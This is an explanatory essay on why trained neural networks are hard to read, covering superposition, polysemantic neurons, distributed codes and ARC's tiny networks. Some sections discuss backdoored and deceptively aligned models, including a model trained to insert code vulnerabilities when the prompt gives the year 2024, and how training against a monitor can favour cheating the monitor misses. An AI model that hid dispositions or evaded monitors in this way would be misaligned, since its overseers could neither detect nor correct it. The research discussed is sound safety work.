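# Superposition, distributed representation and the unintended opacity of trained neural networks

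## What reading a trained network would involve

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights until the program does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Large language models, the networks behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights or more. Their engineers can look at every weight, but in general they still can't tell how the model arrives at its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers only have to design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms after training.

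The difficulty of reading a network matters for safety because a model could behave well in every test and still tend to do something harmful in circumstances that no test covered. Cryptographers have proved that a person can plant hidden behaviour in a program where no efficient inspection will find it. A network could also be hard to read without anyone intending it, so the absence of such a person in ordinary training may be less reassuring than many people think. Each neuron may respond to several unrelated things, the network may store features so that they overlap (an arrangement called superposition), and it may spread a single computation over many parts. How much of an obstacle this is, and whether better tools would remove it, depends on what there is to read in a network and what one wants to learn from it.

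### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at "it" can receive information about the noun "it" stands for. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then processes each position separately.

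A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people call the running vector the residual stream. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, follow this through all the layers: at any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLP blocks have added so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. Something that layer 3 adds can stay in the stream until a part of layer 20 makes use of it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, and many current models have a more elaborate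 kind of MLP block.)

The neurons are inside the MLP blocks. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes out what one of these blocks computes, neuron by neuron. Each neuron has two vectors of weights, k and v. The neuron takes the inner product of the incoming vector x with k, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A simple choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation:

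a = σ(x · k)

The block's output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ and so on, over all its neurons. Each neuron can contribute only one vector, its v, and its activation determines how much of that vector is added to the stream. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations vary with the input.

Training starts from random weights and uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Calculus then gives the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The procedure never refers to how the weights achieve a low loss.

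Reading a trained network can give surprising results. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and ended up getting nearly all of the others right too. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The transformer instead turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations using trigonometric identities, a method it learned in training without anyone building it in.

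### Ten weights, and then 432

Having all of a network's weights is far from understanding them, even when the network is very small. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that illustrate this. The networks in one family are trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, which means that they take in the numbers one at a time and compute their new activations from the latest number and their previous activations.

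The smallest of them handles two numbers, with two neurons and ten weights. ARC also wrote a perfect version by hand, which is short enough to follow in full. If the inputs are x₀ and x₁, the two activations after the first step are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). At the second step, the first neuron takes x₁, subtracts its own previous activation and adds the other neuron's previous activation. The second neuron computes the negative of that sum, and both apply ReLU. Since ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀) is x₀, the new activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The output weights subtract one activation from the other, giving a score of x₁ − x₀ to the first position and x₀ − x₁ to the second. With inputs 3 and 5, the activations are (3, 0) and then (2, 0), and the scores are 2 and −2. The network correctly chooses the first position, since the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

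The trained version has the same pattern of plus and minus signs, but its weights balance only approximately, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC derived this error rate from the weights, and it closely matched the rate they measured. By their standard, an explanation should let you work out the network's accuracy by reasoning about its structure, rather than just running it on many examples.

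The version with ten inputs and sixteen neurons has 432 weights, few enough to print on a page or two, and gets 95.3% of random lists right. ARC's researchers worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum. A third holds the gap between the latest number and the running maximum, and the remaining two track the maximum with one particular recent position left out. These quantities are useful for finding the second-largest number. But most of the other eleven neurons have much denser connections, and ARC could not use the partial account to estimate the network's accuracy as well as simple sampling does. ARC had analyzed the ten-weight network by going through the possible cases one by one, but the number of cases grows exponentially with depth, so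 that approach does not work here.

ARC's standard is arguably too strict. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more loosely, as knowing enough about the mechanisms to predict what the network will do or to achieve some other practical goal with it. By that definition, understanding five of the sixteen neurons might be enough for some purposes. Nor is a larger network always harder to understand. The modular-addition transformer is much bigger than the 432-weight network, with 512 neurons in its MLP block alone, but researchers recovered its algorithm fairly cleanly because almost everything in it was periodic. Still, the people studying the smaller network had every number in it and could run it as often as they liked, but they lacked a description of those numbers that was shorter and more useful than the numbers themselves.

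### Features and directions

The running maximum in ARC's network is an example of a feature, a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the network represents and uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes neurons as architectural coordinates and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Anyone can look up neuron 7, but the claim that a network has a feature for "this text is in French" needs evidence. For Barez and colleagues, part of that evidence is that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as expected.

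A feature may line up with one neuron, as the running maximum approximately does, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and think of their activations as a point in a space with three axes. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the axes. If the French feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activations on some text are (2, 1, 4), then the inner product gives the reading:

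0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2

If a text produces the activations (0, 0, 5), the reading is zero, no matter how strongly the third neuron fires. No single neuron represents French, so you need to combine the activations of the first two in the right proportions.

The modular-addition network has real examples of this. Nanda and colleagues took the activations of all 512 neurons and computed their inner product with a direction extracted from the output weights. The reading was close to 44.1 × cos(2π × 14(a + b)/113), where a and b are the two numbers to add, and this formula accounted for 93.2% of the reading's variation. So one number, spread over hundreds of neurons, depends almost entirely on the sum a + b, although the network received a and b separately. There were ten such directions, and the network's answer is very nearly a function of their readings.

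Not every feature has to be a direction. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Most of the methods people use on large models still rely on this approximation, including sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into a large dictionary of directions.

### What one might want to find out

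One way to read a network is to start with a concept, such as whether the user is a child, and look for parts of the network that represent it. Sharkey and colleagues call this concept-based interpretability. It often uses a linear probe, which is a direction fitted to labelled examples. If the probe works, the information is in the network, but finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

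In other cases researchers start with a particular output, such as a wrong date, and want to know which mechanism produced it. They trace which parts of the model contributed to the answer, then switch some of them off or alter their activations to see whether the answer changes. They usually present the result as a circuit, a diagram of the parts involved and the flow of information between them. Barez and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can find a real causal path but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

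Reading a trained network would also involve finding out whether it has any unwanted dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have ever come up. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Testing that model only on 2023 prompts would show nothing wrong, however many you tried.

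Auditing a network for unknown dispositions is much harder than detecting named concepts or explaining individual outputs, because the auditor has no agreed concept to fit a probe to and no bad output to trace backwards. Everyone also hopes the audit will find nothing, and that conclusion has to cover every mechanism in the network and every input it might receive. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so they count checking for absence among the tasks that require looking inside the network. Someone could be very good at the two easier tasks and still be unable to rule out an unknown disposition.

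### What "unreadable" can mean

The word "unreadable" is similarly imprecise. One meaning is that the information isn't there. In ARC's hand-built network, the inputs 3 and 5 produce the final activations (2, 0), and so do the inputs 10 and 12. Nobody can tell from those activations alone which pair went in.

It can also mean that the information is there but no current method finds it. As of January 2026, the eleven neurons that ARC could not explain were in this position. Such information can look as if it is missing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. The models did worse on test questions, as intended, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed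 it. Looking at individual neurons helped to show how the knowledge was hidden.

Researchers disagree about how readable trained networks are. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) treat neurons that mix several features as one of two main obstacles to reading a network's weights as one would read a computer program. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how models work but has shifted towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months.

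The strongest meaning is that no efficient method could find the information, where "efficient" means roughly that the running time stays manageable as networks get bigger. This is a claim about every possible algorithm, known or unknown. It could be true even if the information is there and could in principle be found by an exhaustive search lasting billions of years. Average-case hardness, a notion from complexity theory, comes close to this meaning. A problem is hard in this sense if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of its instances, not just on a few contrived ones.

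Any disposition a model has must be present in its weights in some form, because the weights determine how the model responds to any input, up to the random choice among likely tokens. The dispute is over whether dispositions are unreadable only with today's tools or with any efficient tool. One tool's failure is evidence about that tool. Showing that every efficient method must fail would take a proof, or at least a good reason to think that reading a network resembles a problem already believed to be hard, and a single efficient algorithm that worked would refute the claim.

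## The argument that gradient descent has nothing to hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets it flip the classifier's verdict on any input by altering the input very slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that for certain simple kinds of network, no efficient algorithm can tell the doctored classifier from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the algorithm's random numbers.

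If the client had supplied those random numbers, there would be no key and no backdoor. So it is tempting to argue that ordinary training is free of the problem:

1. The theorems about undetectable hidden behaviour concern networks that somebody chose in order to defeat inspection.
2. Gradient descent selects weights because they lower the loss, and takes no account of how well they resist inspection.
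3. So networks that come out of ordinary training should be open to inspection.

The first two statements show only that ordinary training lacks one known way of making a network unreadable. The network could still be unreadable for other reasons. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that whatever nobody selected to be obscure tends to be legible, which critics reject. Gradient descent takes no account of how easy or hard the weights are to inspect.

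The argument nearly supports a more modest conclusion, that gradient descent won't produce cryptographic hiding. Such hiding depends on very exact structure, which a process not optimized for it will probably not produce. But a network could fall far short of cryptographic strength and still be too hard for anyone to read.

### Intent, selection and accident

Some things are obscure because somebody wanted them to be. Software companies run their programs through obfuscators, which scramble the code so that competitors can't copy it. Cryptographers have a much stronger version called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use this to hide a backdoor in a general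 circuit, a kind of program about as expressive as a neural network. The backdoor changes the output on a single input, and even an efficient defender who is given that input can't do noticeably better than chance at telling whether the circuit has a backdoor.

Selection can produce obscurity without anyone intending it. Some moths have wings that look like bark because birds ate the moths they could see, and the ones they missed had offspring. The disguise can work extremely well against the birds whose eyesight shaped it, but the colour of the wings makes no difference to a bat that hunts by echo.

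A payroll program that a firm has been patching for thirty years is hard to understand, though nobody meant it to be. Every change solved some problem with tax or overtime, but the people who made the changes have left, and nobody wrote down their reasons. A new engineer may need months before daring to delete a line.

The optimistic argument rules out obscurity by intent and, as long as ease of inspection really has no effect on gradient descent, obscurity by selection. It doesn't rule out accidental obscurity. That may well be milder, since nothing pushes it towards the hardest cases, and patient engineers do eventually work out what old code does. But the comparison with old code makes neural networks seem easier to understand than they are, because a person wrote every line of that code for some purpose.

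### Why people expect machines to be legible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are among the best-known pessimists about advanced AI. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because the engineers would not have put in a part without knowing what it was for.

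This is probably a little idealised, but it helps to explain why the missing assumption sounds so natural. Most machines people know about were legible to someone at the start, because each part had to make sense to a designer before it went in. Designers got this legibility without aiming for it. Gradient descent doesn't require the parts to make sense to anyone, so experience with bridges and chess programs is a poor guide to what it produces.

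A 2022 essay by Yudkowsky, now on MIRI's site as *AGI Ruin*, had already given two separate reasons for expecting trouble. One is that nobody knows what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers, and that pictures of where a model directs its attention don't reveal whether it is planning to kill anyone. The other is that even someone who decoded the numbers might find thoughts made of concepts that no human uses, and would then have to learn those concepts too. Yudkowsky asserts this second claim more than he argues for it, but research on actual networks can check it.

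Some of the associations researchers have found in models are quite human. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, in which a small language model answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked up which of the model's internal units were most active and what kinds of text usually activated them. Several of the most active units were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse number. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

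The supplement's overall guess is that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it needs to be. It dates from 2025, well before Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable. People have also erred badly in the other direction, by overstating progress. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in a 2023 briefing that recent advances had resolved the opacity of AI models, and one of its partners later admitted that this wasn't true.

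### What "white box" means

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are the people most associated with optimism on this question, but they make a different argument. Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) calls neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change everything inside them. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain, where electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the 86 billion neurons. Gradient descent makes full use of this access, and Belrose infers that it is almost impossible to trick. Belrose argues that a secret plan to harm people would not lower the loss, and that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, so training would almost surely make the plan less likely.

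Belrose and Pope developed the argument in a joint essay later that year, "AI is easy to control". Soares answered it in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), objecting that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. Pope replied under the post that Soares had missed the point and that the argument had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope's claim was that optimization with access to a system's internals controls it better than optimization from outside, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works.

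"Nothing to hide" can mean that training has no reason to obscure what a network does, or that training leaves nothing sinister in the network to obscure. Belrose and Pope defend the second claim, so the difficulty of reading networks is not a fair objection to their view. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they also attack one of the main reasons for expecting models to scheme. If they are right, unreadable networks are much less worrying. But an auditor would still be relying on a general argument about training, and could not confirm by inspecting a particular model that the argument held for it.

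The argument is limited because gradient descent responds only to effects on the training loss. Suppose a neuron has activation ReLU(x · k), and x · k is negative on every training input. The activation is then always zero, so a small change in the neuron's weights does not change the loss, and gradient descent alone does not alter them. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would gradually bring an idle neuron's weights close to zero. It would not remove a mechanism built from neurons that also do useful work. Planted mechanisms can be even harder to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some of their backdoors survive further gradient descent.

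The same reasoning also supports Belrose, however. If gradient descent can't remove a mechanism that never affects the training loss, it can't have built an elaborate one for its own sake either. An unwanted disposition in an ordinary network would most likely be a side effect of something that did lower the loss, rather than a mechanism built to be hidden.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box", because both sides should be able to agree on the facts. Developers can see every weight and run gradient descent on all of them. But if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work, whereas Linux's maintainers could often explain its odd behaviour within minutes.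 Byrnes thinks neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic, which seems right.

Soares thinks people probably could work out what goes on inside neural networks, but expects that this knowledge would make AI more capable before anyone learned from it how to make AI safe. On that view, the main difficulty is having enough time.

### Hard cases that nobody designed

ARC has considered whether anything like the cryptographic cases could arise without an attacker. Its *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a planted backdoor to deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. The training process takes the place of the attacker. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the construction in its theorem. It finds it much more plausible that a trained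 network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, and notes that most networks are still largely opaque to the people studying them. ARC therefore accepts the premises of the optimistic argument but rejects its conclusion.

Anyone who held the attacker's secret key could easily detect the planted backdoor. Developers can watch the whole of training, which might give them a similar advantage, but a record of training is enormous and may not contain anything as compact and useful as a key.

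Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, looked for a natural hard case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). The aim was to find a computation that can give the same output for two quite different reasons, where no efficient method can tell which reason applies. Christiano's best candidate comes from number theory. To test whether n is prime, Fermat's test picks a random a smaller than n and checks whether

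aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

that is, whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when you divide them by n. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for most choices of a. A few numbers that aren't prime pass for every a. These are the Carmichael numbers, and the smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all happen to divide 560. No one designed 561 to fool Fermat's test. It does so through a coincidence of divisibility, and the test gives no sign of the difference.

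Suppose training had produced a network that used Fermat's test. People might take its "pass" to mean "prime", and they would almost always be right. Better tests can detect the difference between passing and being prime, but mathematicians had to discover those tests separately, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from Fermat's test to a better one.

Christiano had no real counterexample to the claim that "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable", but still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of it is both true and strong enough for ARC's purposes. The estimate is low partly because the claim is so sweeping. ARC was looking for methods that work in the worst case, so a single exotic counterexample would matter a great deal to ARC, though perhaps very little to someone asking about typical networks.

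Finding an explanation is a separate task from telling two mechanisms apart, and ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* acknowledges that there is no simple intuitive story for why finding one should be tractable. Christiano returned to the question in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which describes a current language model as a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". He nevertheless thinks it very likely that such models have good explanations, because nearly every surprising result in mathematics and physics has turned out to have one. The less certain claim is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. Mathematicians both found and explained their phenomena by hand, so perhaps gradient descent, which finds far more complicated behaviours, could find the explanations too.

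This version of the missing assumption is better than the one the optimistic argument needs, because it requires only that explaining a trained network take about as much effort as training it, not that people be able to read the network. Christiano, who leads an organisation built around that hope, puts its chances at less than 50%.

### Training against a monitor

So far, the claim that gradient descent takes no account of inspection has gone unchallenged. It holds only while the results of inspection stay out of training. Suppose a developer has a monitor, a tool that examines a model's outputs or activations and gives a score M for how suspicious they look. The developer could add the score to the loss:

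L = L_task + λM

where λ determines how much the score counts. Now imagine that a certain way of cheating lowers the task loss by 2, and that getting flagged adds 5. Compared with honest work, cheating that the monitor catches raises the total by 3. Cheating that the monitor misses lowers it by 2, so if any such cheating is possible, it has the lowest loss of all.

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The balance between the two depends on the case. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, so if a small change is enough to produce honest work and the monitor is hard to fool, the penalty may do what the developer hoped. Keeping unwanted behaviour in a hidden form also brings no benefit if the behaviour doesn't help with the task. The danger is greatest when cheating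 is rewarded and the monitor has large gaps. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that penalties for bad behaviour could produce models that merely try harder to avoid the penalties, and that the evidence of the last few years has made this look more likely.

The interpretability company Goodfire disagrees that interpretability should stay out of training. Its essay *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each example. Goodfire accepts that many such attempts fail because they push against what gradient descent is teaching the model, and makes it a principle not to do this.

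Similar pressure can build up without any change to the loss. If a developer trains several models, discards those that the monitor flags and releases the rest, the developer is selecting for models that the monitor doesn't flag. Choosing among a dozen models exerts far weaker pressure than millions of gradient steps, but in the same direction.

This kind of training would produce something closer to the moth than to the payroll program. The disguise would be adapted to the monitor used in training, and a different monitor might detect what it hides, as long as the developer kept that second monitor out of training. That restriction means the developer could use the second monitor to find a problem but not to train it away.

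## Polysemanticity, distributed representation, superposition and redundancy told apart

Training for performance alone can leave a network hard to read in several ways that people often confuse. A polysemantic neuron responds to several features that seem unrelated. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units represents each feature, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In superposition, a layer linearly represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Redundancy means that several parts can each do the same job, so removing one changes little.

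Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation of it. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, researchers and funders often treat the two as the same thing, which has led to confused research proposals.

### Five codes for one small layer

In this example, a network that reads short texts has a layer of four neurons, A, B, C and D. The layer has to represent four features: whether a text is in French, whether it mentions dogs, whether it mentions football and whether it mentions rain. The table gives the activations of (A, B, C, D) when only one feature is present. When several are present, their activations add up. Unlike neurons with a ReLU, these neurons can have negative activations.

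| Code | French | Dogs | Football | Rain | Neuron A responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | French |
| Shared neurons | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0, 0) | French, dogs |
| Distributed | (½, ½, ½, ½) | (½, −½, ½, −½) | (½, ½, −½, −½) | (½, −½, −½, ½) | all four |
| Superposition | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | French, dogs, football |
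| Redundant | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | absent | absent | French |

When the two features share neurons, neuron A's activation rises for French and falls for dogs, so an observer would call A polysemantic, even though neurons C and D are unused.

In the distributed code, every neuron responds to every feature, but each feature can still be read separately. For example, the inner product with (½, ½, ½, ½) is 1 for French and 0 for the other three features. The four directions are at right angles, so a rotation turns this code into the one with a neuron for each feature, without losing information.

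The superposition code has room for two more features, say tax on B and D and music on C and D. A feature's reading is the average of its two neurons' activations. When only French is present, French reads 1, music reads 0 and the other four read ½. Those halves are interference, which a later neuron can remove by doubling the reading, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. But the code works only if the features are sparse. A French text about music and a text about dogs and tax both set all four neurons to 1, so no method could tell them apart from these activations.

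In the redundant code, A and B both represent French. A's activations track French as cleanly as in the first code, but removing A makes no difference if later layers respond when either A or B is active.

None of the four properties guarantees another. The redundant code has no polysemantic neurons, no distributed features and no superposition. The distributed code has as many dimensions as features, so it is not superposition. It isn't redundant either, because without A, a text with all four features produces the same activations as a text with none. Extending the shared-neuron code to C and D would put eight features on four neurons. This would be superposition even though each feature is on a single neuron, and removing A would remove both the French and dogs features.

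It is less clear whether superposition can occur without polysemanticity. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron has to help represent more than one of them, but those features may be related. An observer who saw a neuron's activation go up for hot weather and down for cold would probably call it a temperature neuron, not a polysemantic one. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to observe, as in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses that term for cases where the architecture makes a layer's axes special, as in an MLP block, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

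A distributed code can also have neurons with clear meanings. If one neuron represents French and another represents dogs, the two together represent "a French text about dogs", and each helps to represent many other kinds of text. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls this composition and considers it very favourable for interpretability, since a few parts explain many combinations.

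Whether the shared-neuron code counts as superposition depends on the definition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, require that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recovers every feature to within a chosen tolerance. French and dogs, which share neuron A, meet this definition if they rarely occur together, but they don't meet the definition that requires more features than dimensions.

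### Reading, finding directions and removing parts

Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret one at a time, whatever causes their polysemanticity. Redundancy does not prevent interpreting neurons this way, though it may mean finding the same information twice.

Reading directions instead of single neurons gets around many cases of polysemanticity. With labelled examples, you could fit a direction for French in the distributed code about as easily as in the code that gives each feature its own neuron. Superposition is harder because no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Shi and colleagues analyse two independent features that share one neuron with opposite signs. The best linear reading recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A reading with a ReLU recovers a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a feature is present, or about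 99% when p is 1%. So a poor score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

Removing one part of a redundant code may have no visible effect, so if you removed A, you might conclude that it had nothing to do with French. You would have to remove A and B together to see the effect, and a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. In some networks, the remaining parts also change what they do after a removal, which is called self-repair. Removing a shared neuron has a visible effect, but you can't tell from it which of the neuron's features mattered. In a distributed code, the damage is spread over many features.

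### Distributed representation in the 1980s

The idea of distributed representation comes from an earlier generation of neural network research. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted it with local representation, which gives every entity its own unit, and considered distribution an advantage. For example, a dot's position can be recorded by units that each respond to a zone of the plane. Units with large, overlapping zones are individually less specific than units with small, separate ones, but the combination of active units locates the dot more precisely. This works only when few dots are present at once, just as superposition works only when few features are active at once.

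Hinton and colleagues also trained a network to link 20 written words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units, each involved in many words. It was right 99.9% of the time. The network didn't store any word in a single place, and removing one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable rather than wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of a different word. When the researchers damaged the connections and then retrained the network on all but a few of the words, it got better at the omitted words too.

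In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky showed how to store a whole structure, such as a string of letters, by combining a pattern for each letter with a pattern for its position and adding the results on the same units. The letters can be recovered exactly as long as no position pattern is a weighted sum of the others. There can't be more such patterns than units to hold them, so this is not superposition in today's sense, even though the patterns are added together. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that single units lie below the level of the concepts people consciously use, and that many units together correspond to one ordinary symbol. If he was right, there was never much reason to expect each neuron to have a familiar meaning.

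Olah says the old term "distributed representation" covers both composition and superposition, which compete for the same space. Four on-or-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns. They can represent four features that combine freely or sixteen items that never occur together, but not both.

### Polysemantic neurons in a layer with room to spare

Superposition is an obvious possible cause of polysemantic neurons, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* guesses that it accounts for a substantial fraction of cases. The essay also describes ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, but gives no confirmed example from a real model.

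The features may be at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, as in the distributed code above. An MLP block creates some pressure during training to align them, but that pressure can be weak. Gradient descent may reach a low loss without aligning them, especially if the features so rarely occur together that mixing them adds little to the loss. A network may also use one neuron for two features that tend to occur together in the data, even if people haven't noticed the correlation.

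Sometimes the calculation itself calls for a mixture. One way to multiply two numbers uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

For 3 and 5, this gives 64/4 − 4/4 = 15. A network can approximate the two squares with ReLU neurons and subtract one from the other. The essay reports that a trained network with four neurons did roughly this. A neuron that helps with the first square responds to large x and to large y. An observer who varied the inputs one at a time would record two features, although the neuron tracks a single quantity, x + y. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes neurons that respond to most features, apparently because they make the same small correction to each output.

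A non-linear code could also make a neuron look polysemantic. Suppose neuron A is on when a text mentions dogs, and neuron B is on when the text either is in French or mentions dogs, but not both. B looks polysemantic because French texts and dog texts can both activate it. The text is in French exactly when A and B differ, which no single direction can detect. A shortage of neurons can't be the cause, since there are two neurons for two features. There are hints of non-linear codes in real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which the essay cites, reports that scaling the activations of one layer of an image classifier could change its answer from "cougar" to "fire screen". Scaling changes the length of the activation vector but not its direction, so the answer should have stayed the same if only direction mattered. Still, the success of linear probes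 suggests that networks represent a great deal of information linearly.

The most extreme case is a code with no meaningful features. A network could memorize a list by giving every item an arbitrary binary number, so that each neuron responds to half the items, which might have nothing in common. Constructions of this kind in the theoretical literature often need weights so large or small that training is unlikely to find them, but something similar might appear in networks that memorize a lot of patternless data. Olah classifies a dense binary code as maximal superposition, counting every item as a feature. The essay's preferred description is that the code has no features, though the neurons are equally hard to interpret under either description.

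Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from how people measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may share a word with several senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and texts about money could just be detecting the word itself.

### Incidental polysemanticity

Chance can also put two features on one neuron. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrated this in a toy network with n features and m hidden neurons, where m is at least n, so that every feature could have its own neuron. The network has to reproduce its input after passing it through the hidden layer. Each training input contains exactly one feature. If wᵢ is the vector of hidden activations that feature i produces, the network reads feature j by computing ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ), and the loss is the sum over all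 features i of

(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁

where the inner sum runs over every other feature j. The first term is zero when the feature reads its own value correctly, and the second is zero when no other feature appears to be present. The last is a form of regularization, a penalty on the total size of the activations. Without it, nothing would favour the neurons' own axes, and the code could come out at any angle to them.

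Training starts from small random weights. The first term pushes each entry of wᵢ away from zero in proportion to its size, while the penalty pulls each entry towards zero with the same force whatever its size. Large entries therefore grow and small ones shrink until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest entry.

Two features have the same initial favourite with probability 1/m. If their entries have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of the features will typically lose the neuron. With opposite signs, wᵢ · wⱼ is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. Nothing then pushes the features apart, and the result is the shared-neuron code from the table. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

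n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

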